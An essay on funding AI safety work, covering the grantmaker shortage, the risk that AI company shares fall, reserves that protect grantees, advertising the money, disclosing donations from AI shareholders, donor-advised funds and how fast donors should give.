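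In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate turns the job down, often nobody else fills it, and the money goes unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the two sources are not fully independent.

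The Future Fund's record doesn't settle whether more staff would have helped. Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, questioned the need for more. He named, offhand, five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study or test AI models; MATS, which trains researchers; and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to give millions to such groups. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers before it could do the same.

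Muehlhauser did not discuss the five by name, but he gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other donors are scarce.
- It could use the money well, but not well enough to clear the funding bar.
- It has grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal.

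Only the last two are shortages of staff. New donors could fix the first without hiring anyone, as long as the organisation will take their money. Tarbell and METR refuse or restrict gifts from AI company staff, so they are better causes for donors who made their money elsewhere.

Muehlhauser's better argument for hiring is that new staff would spend most of their time working out which projects are missing and finding people to found them, which takes much longer than judging an application. He also reported that several people his team had hired straight from university or graduate school moved large sums within 18 months. But beginners need experienced managers, which limits how many a team can take on.

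The money spent on early hiring is a small risk. If a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and the expected donations never come, the loss is 1% of the $30 million that person might have granted. Losing a good researcher to grantmaking may be a larger risk. One reader estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the 1,400 figure was probably too low, and that much of the job is bringing in people who do not work on AI safety yet, which is a fair answer if grantmakers do bring them in.

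Another reader proposed training grantmakers in stages. Beginners would make very small grants part-time, and those who did well would get larger budgets and perhaps a permanent job. This is an attractive use of the months before the lock-up ends. But a grant can take years to show results, so early promotions would mostly reward beginners for agreeing with their assessors.

### What if the shares fall by half?

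In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, but personally would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of losing 80% is an average loss of 8%, but a charity would probably lose nothing, and if the companies did crash, it might lose most of its income. Chen suspected that older funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI.

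A donor can protect grantees by promising only money from shares already sold and setting aside enough for the whole grant. In a hypothetical example, a donor promises a research group $1 million a year for three years and earmarks 30,000 shares worth $100 each. After the first payment, the price falls to $50 and stays there.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve: sell 10,000 shares each year | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
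| Reserve for one extra year: sell 20,000 shares at the start | $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Full reserve: sell all 30,000 shares at the start | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

If the group employs five people at $200,000 each, it has to lay off two or three of them in the second year unless the donor has a reserve. A reserve for one extra year gives them a year to find other work or another funder. A very rich donor could make up the shortfall in this one grant by selling more shares, but not if the donor had promised the rest to other charities.

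A donor who sells shares to fund the reserve misses any later gain on them. If the shares had doubled instead of halving, the donor who waited could have paid the group in full and still had $2 million left. If halving and doubling were equally likely, the 20,000 unsold shares would be worth $2.5 million on average, compared with $2 million in cash. Many employees would find that potential gain hard to give up. In March, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic staff willing to sell, and that many seemed to think the company was worth more than its valuation.

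A full reserve also ties up money. The same $3 million could fund three groups for one year each, and AI safety changes so quickly that a three-year plan may be out of date after one year. The middle row of the table is probably the best compromise for most grants. A full reserve makes more sense when the donor asks someone to leave a secure job or move to another country.

A reserve would be safer now than in 2022 because a bankruptcy estate is unlikely to try to reclaim it, but donors would need to move the money out of the company's shares and out of their own control. A reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought that if FTX's donors had followed Phil Trammell's advice to save, much of their money might have been set aside, but any savings held in FTX shares would have been lost with the rest.

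Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't build a reserve until the lock-up ends, so charities should be careful about hiring before then. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving (2026) argued in *Preparing for a Flush Future* that this was a great time to move into direct work or found an organisation, partly because experienced people would be scarce when the money came. He may be right, but the people who did this in 2022 were the most exposed when FTX failed. Making such a move is much safer for someone with two years of funding in the bank than for someone relying on a pledge.

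One of the people Chen consulted wondered whether a crash would matter so much, since money for AI safety would do less good if AI had stalled. That might be true for the world as a whole, but a crash could still hurt someone who had left a job because of a promised grant.

### Should anyone advertise the money?

In May 2026, Ransohoff wrote in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that hundreds of billions of dollars would soon be available for philanthropy. Another essay, *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, put the new giving at around $50 billion a year and warned that nobody was ready for it. Berger thought Ransohoff had done an important service by getting people's attention. New organisations take time to build, and people outside the movement will not start them if they have never heard of the money.

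The evidence from 2022 supports criticizing how the Future Fund advertised more than it supports staying silent about the money. Some effective altruists would have preferred more discretion because they remembered warnings that year about people pretending to care about a cause to get a grant, and they feared that talk of billions would attract scammers. But nobody knows how many of the fund's applicants were insincere, and its short deadline affected who applied as much as its publicity did.

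Funders can no longer keep the money secret, because newspapers around the world reported Anthropic's record listing and the size of its founders' pledges. But funders can still choose what to emphasise. An announcement that a fund needs someone to build a particular safety test will interest different people from an announcement that it has $1 billion to spend. If established funders said little, insiders would still hear about the money from friends, and capable strangers would be at a greater disadvantage.

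A reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested asking applicants for proof of novel work, such as a small project or a detailed piece of research that does something useful about the problem and that others had not done. Such work is harder to fake than enthusiasm, although AI can now help people write an impressive report on a subject they barely understand. The requirement also favours people who can afford to work unpaid. A funder could reduce that unfairness by paying a few thousand dollars for the first project and deciding on a larger grant afterwards.

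### What should grantees and fundraisers disclose?

Another reader of the same essay worried less about scammers than about honest organisations that would avoid offending donors from AI companies. The reader proposed several precautions, which would apply to money from anyone who still works at a frontier company or holds much of their wealth in AI shares:

- Organisations would publish how much of their income comes from such people.
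- Many would limit its share of their budget.
- Groups whose independence matters most, such as those advising on AI policy, would refuse large gifts from these donors.
- Sensitive groups would get longer funding, or some protection against a donor who declines to renew a grant.
- Other donors would pay for more work that might upset AI shareholders.

In 2022, a grantee could have disclosed all its FTX funding and still learned nothing about the fraud. The more useful lesson is that few people discussed dependence on one donor. Discussing it matters more now that many grantees work on the donors' own industry.

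Limiting donations from AI shareholders can cost a group far more than disclosing them. Suppose a group raises $2 million from other sources and lets AI shareholders provide at most a quarter of its budget. It can accept only about $670,000 from them, even if they offer $5 million. Giving up the rest might be worthwhile for an organisation that audits AI companies, but it would make little sense for one that works on malaria.

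Giving through funds also makes disclosure harder. If Anthropic employees give to a pooled fund, its grantees may not know how much of their grant came from those employees. Donors can also give anonymously through some charitable accounts. For the proposal to work, the funds would have to publish the share of their money that comes from AI companies' shareholders.

ElliotTep wanted fundraisers to say openly when they want to ask for money, make it easy to refuse, describe a project's real aims and weaknesses, and build genuine relationships with donors. He had seen people ask a donor for advice when they wanted a grant, and present work meant to help chickens as a climate project. Nick replied that ElliotTep's rules could conflict, because asking for money early can spoil a relationship. Nick was also not always sure of his own motives when he enjoyed a donor's company.

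These rules are sensible, but they put honest fundraisers at a disadvantage if others ignore them. Donors can help by refusing to fund anyone who misled them and by telling other donors why. Anschell also thought charities should spend more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest policies and checks for past misconduct, because one organisation's scandal can damage others. Those checks would have cost very little compared with the legal bills that followed FTX's collapse.

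### Can donors be too careful?

Almost all of these precautions give a busy donor a reason to wait, and donor-advised funds make waiting easy. A donor-advised fund is an account run by a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money and can keep it invested until the donor recommends a grant. US private foundations, by contrast, must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year.

Reich called these accounts "a scandal". He argued that the public gives up tax revenue straight away, while the money may go unused for years and the sponsor earns fees for as long as it stays invested. Berger was less worried because he understood the average payout to be around 20% a year. Reich replied that sponsors do not publish figures for each account. The average would be 20% even if two accounts out of ten gave away everything and the other eight gave nothing.

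Reich asked donors who use these accounts to commit to giving away 10% or 20% a year. The choice of rate matters a lot to someone who expects AI to become dangerous very soon. If the investments earn 5% a year, an account that pays out 10% of its balance each year takes about 12 years to shrink by half. At 20%, it takes about four years. Even the higher rate could be too slow for a donor who thinks the next two years matter most.

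The accounts are still a convenient place for the reserve in the earlier example, because a donor can give shares to one without paying tax on their gain, and the sponsor can then sell them. Unlike money with no set recipient, a reserve already belongs, in effect, to particular grantees who know when they will be paid. Canelakes reported that Anthropic has pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local charities through 2027. The account has a purpose and an end date, and the first $500,000 has already gone to a food bank and other local groups.

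How quickly donors give could matter more than any of their other choices. Berger estimated that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors might have $400 billion between them, so giving away 10% a year would mean $40 billion. Reich said that rich people had tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year during earlier waves of philanthropy, which would mean $4 billion to $6 billion here. Even if slow donors wasted none of that smaller sum, fast donors would have to waste more than four-fifths of their $40 billion to do as little good, assuming the slow donors left the rest of their money unspent.

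That comparison makes fast giving look better than it is, since the slow donors would keep their capital and some fast grants could do harm. But a donor who already has cash can act without waiting for the rest. Berger advised such donors to spend faster now, while cost-effective projects still lack money and before much larger sums arrive. Reich suggested that people who cannot decide should give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, instead of leaving it in an account. For a donor set on AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a staffed fund that can start spending this year.

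### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes would shrink if funders collected better data, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of values |
|---|---|---|
| Funds or regrantors | Do regrantors find good projects that funds miss? | How much waste is worth accepting to spread power more widely? |
| Hiring early | Do good projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them? | Very little |
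| Reserves | How likely is a crash, and would money still be useful after one? | What does a donor owe to people who relied on a promise? |
| Publicity | Does it attract more capable founders or more opportunists? | How much should a funder spend to give strangers a fair chance? |
| Disclosure and limits | Do grantees soften their work to please donors? | How much income should a critic give up to be independent? |
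| Speed | How soon will the most dangerous period begin? | How should donors weigh people in need today against future generations? |

The hiring dispute should be the easiest to resolve. Coefficient Giving could publish how many promising applications it rejected or delayed only because staff had no time, without naming the applicants. Regranting would take longer to test because someone would have to follow the projects for several years. No one will be able to check a forecast of when AI will become dangerous until it is too late to use the answer.

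Reich and Berger have argued over a deeper question of values for about 15 years. Reich sees large-scale philanthropy as private power over public life, so he thinks it needs public scrutiny even when the donor means well. Berger sees it as an extension of ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a better world. A donor who shares Reich's view might avoid paying for campaigns to change AI law, or at least want voters to know who paid for them. A donor who shares Berger's view might think a $100 million gift needs no more public justification than a $100 one.
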